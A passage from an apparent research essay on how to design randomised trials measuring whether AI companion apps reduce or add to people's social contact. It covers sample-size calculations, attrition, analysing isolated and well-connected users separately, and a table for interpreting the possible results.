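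A companion may help isolated people but harm well-connected ones, so researchers should plan to analyse the two groups separately. They should measure isolation before the trial begins, because the companion may change it. They can also randomise within each group, as the therapy-dog researchers did with dog owners and non-owners, so that chance cannot put most of the isolated people in one arm of the trial.

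The trial should last for months, with a final survey at least a year after it starts, because a friendship can survive a month of neglect. But long trials lose participants, as Zhang and colleagues' follow-up did. Short monthly questionnaires, with a bonus for completing the last one, would probably keep more people than two long surveys a year apart. Researchers would also know when each dropout stopped answering and whether that person was already seeing fewer people.

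### How many people a trial needs

A trial has to be large enough to detect effects of the size that companions plausibly have. With two equal groups, each needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an effect that does not exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. An effect of 0.2 therefore requires 392 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 requires four times as many, or 1,568.

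If only half the people offered a companion use it, and nobody in the other group does, an effect of 0.2 among users becomes an average of 0.1 across everyone offered one. The trial then needs 1,568 people in each group instead of 392.

| Effect among users (standard deviations) | People per group if everyone offered a companion uses it | People per group if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 697 |
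| 0.2 | 392 | 1,568 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 6,272 |

If a fifth of participants drop out, a trial that needs 1,568 people per group to finish has to recruit 1,960 per group. Adjusting for how much social contact participants had at the start reduces the number needed, because it removes differences between people that have nothing to do with the companion. If contact at the start has a correlation of r with contact at the end, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, that factor is 0.51, so 1,568 becomes about 800.

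By this standard most existing trials are small. The student trial had about 100 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.4. Zhao and colleagues planned their experiment to detect effects of 0.3 or more, but the differences they found in loneliness and social contact were between 0.10 and 0.18. Repeated surveys made their estimates more precise than the simple formula implies. Even so, when a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, chance tends to inflate the estimates that reach significance, so the true effects may be smaller still. The French trial, with roughly 6,000 people in each group, could detect an effect of about 0.05.

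A large sample can also make trivial effects statistically significant. In the Flourish trial, loneliness fell significantly more among people who had the app, but the standardised coefficient was only −0.03. This appears to be the six-week study De Freitas cites as evidence that a companion can make students feel closer to their university, though that gain fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Researchers should decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter, such as half an hour of company a week.

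Testing whether the effect differs between isolated and well-connected users takes even more people. If half the participants are isolated, a trial needs 1,568 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 between the two effects, four times as many as it needs to detect an overall effect of 0.2. If only a fifth are isolated, it needs 2,450 per group. Recruiting extra isolated people adds fewer participants than enlarging the whole trial, and they are the people most often said to be likely to benefit.

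### What each result would mean

The table shows how to interpret the results of a large, year-long trial comparing a companion with carrying on as usual. "Unchanged" means that the estimate is precise enough to rule out any loss or gain in contact that would matter. A small trial that finds no significant difference has not shown that contact is unchanged.

| Contact with people | Users' wellbeing | If the users were isolated | If the users were well connected |
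|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Substitution that harms the people with the least company to lose | Substitution, with a companion worth less to users than the company it replaced |
| Down | Up | Substitution, but the direct benefit outweighs the lost contact, at least for the user | Substitution that users may welcome; friends' reports would show who bears the cost |
| Unchanged | Up | Compensation, if the companion fills hours when nobody was available | Supplement: support from the companion comes on top of support from people |
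| Unchanged | Down | Harm by another route, such as dependence on the companion or distress when it changes | Possibly spillover, with the same hours of company but less satisfying ones |
| Up | Up | Supplement: the companion may have given users the confidence to seek company | Supplement, perhaps through advice or rehearsal that improves existing friendships |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No important effect on average, though gains and losses may cancel out | The same, and little reason to either promote or restrict companions for this group |
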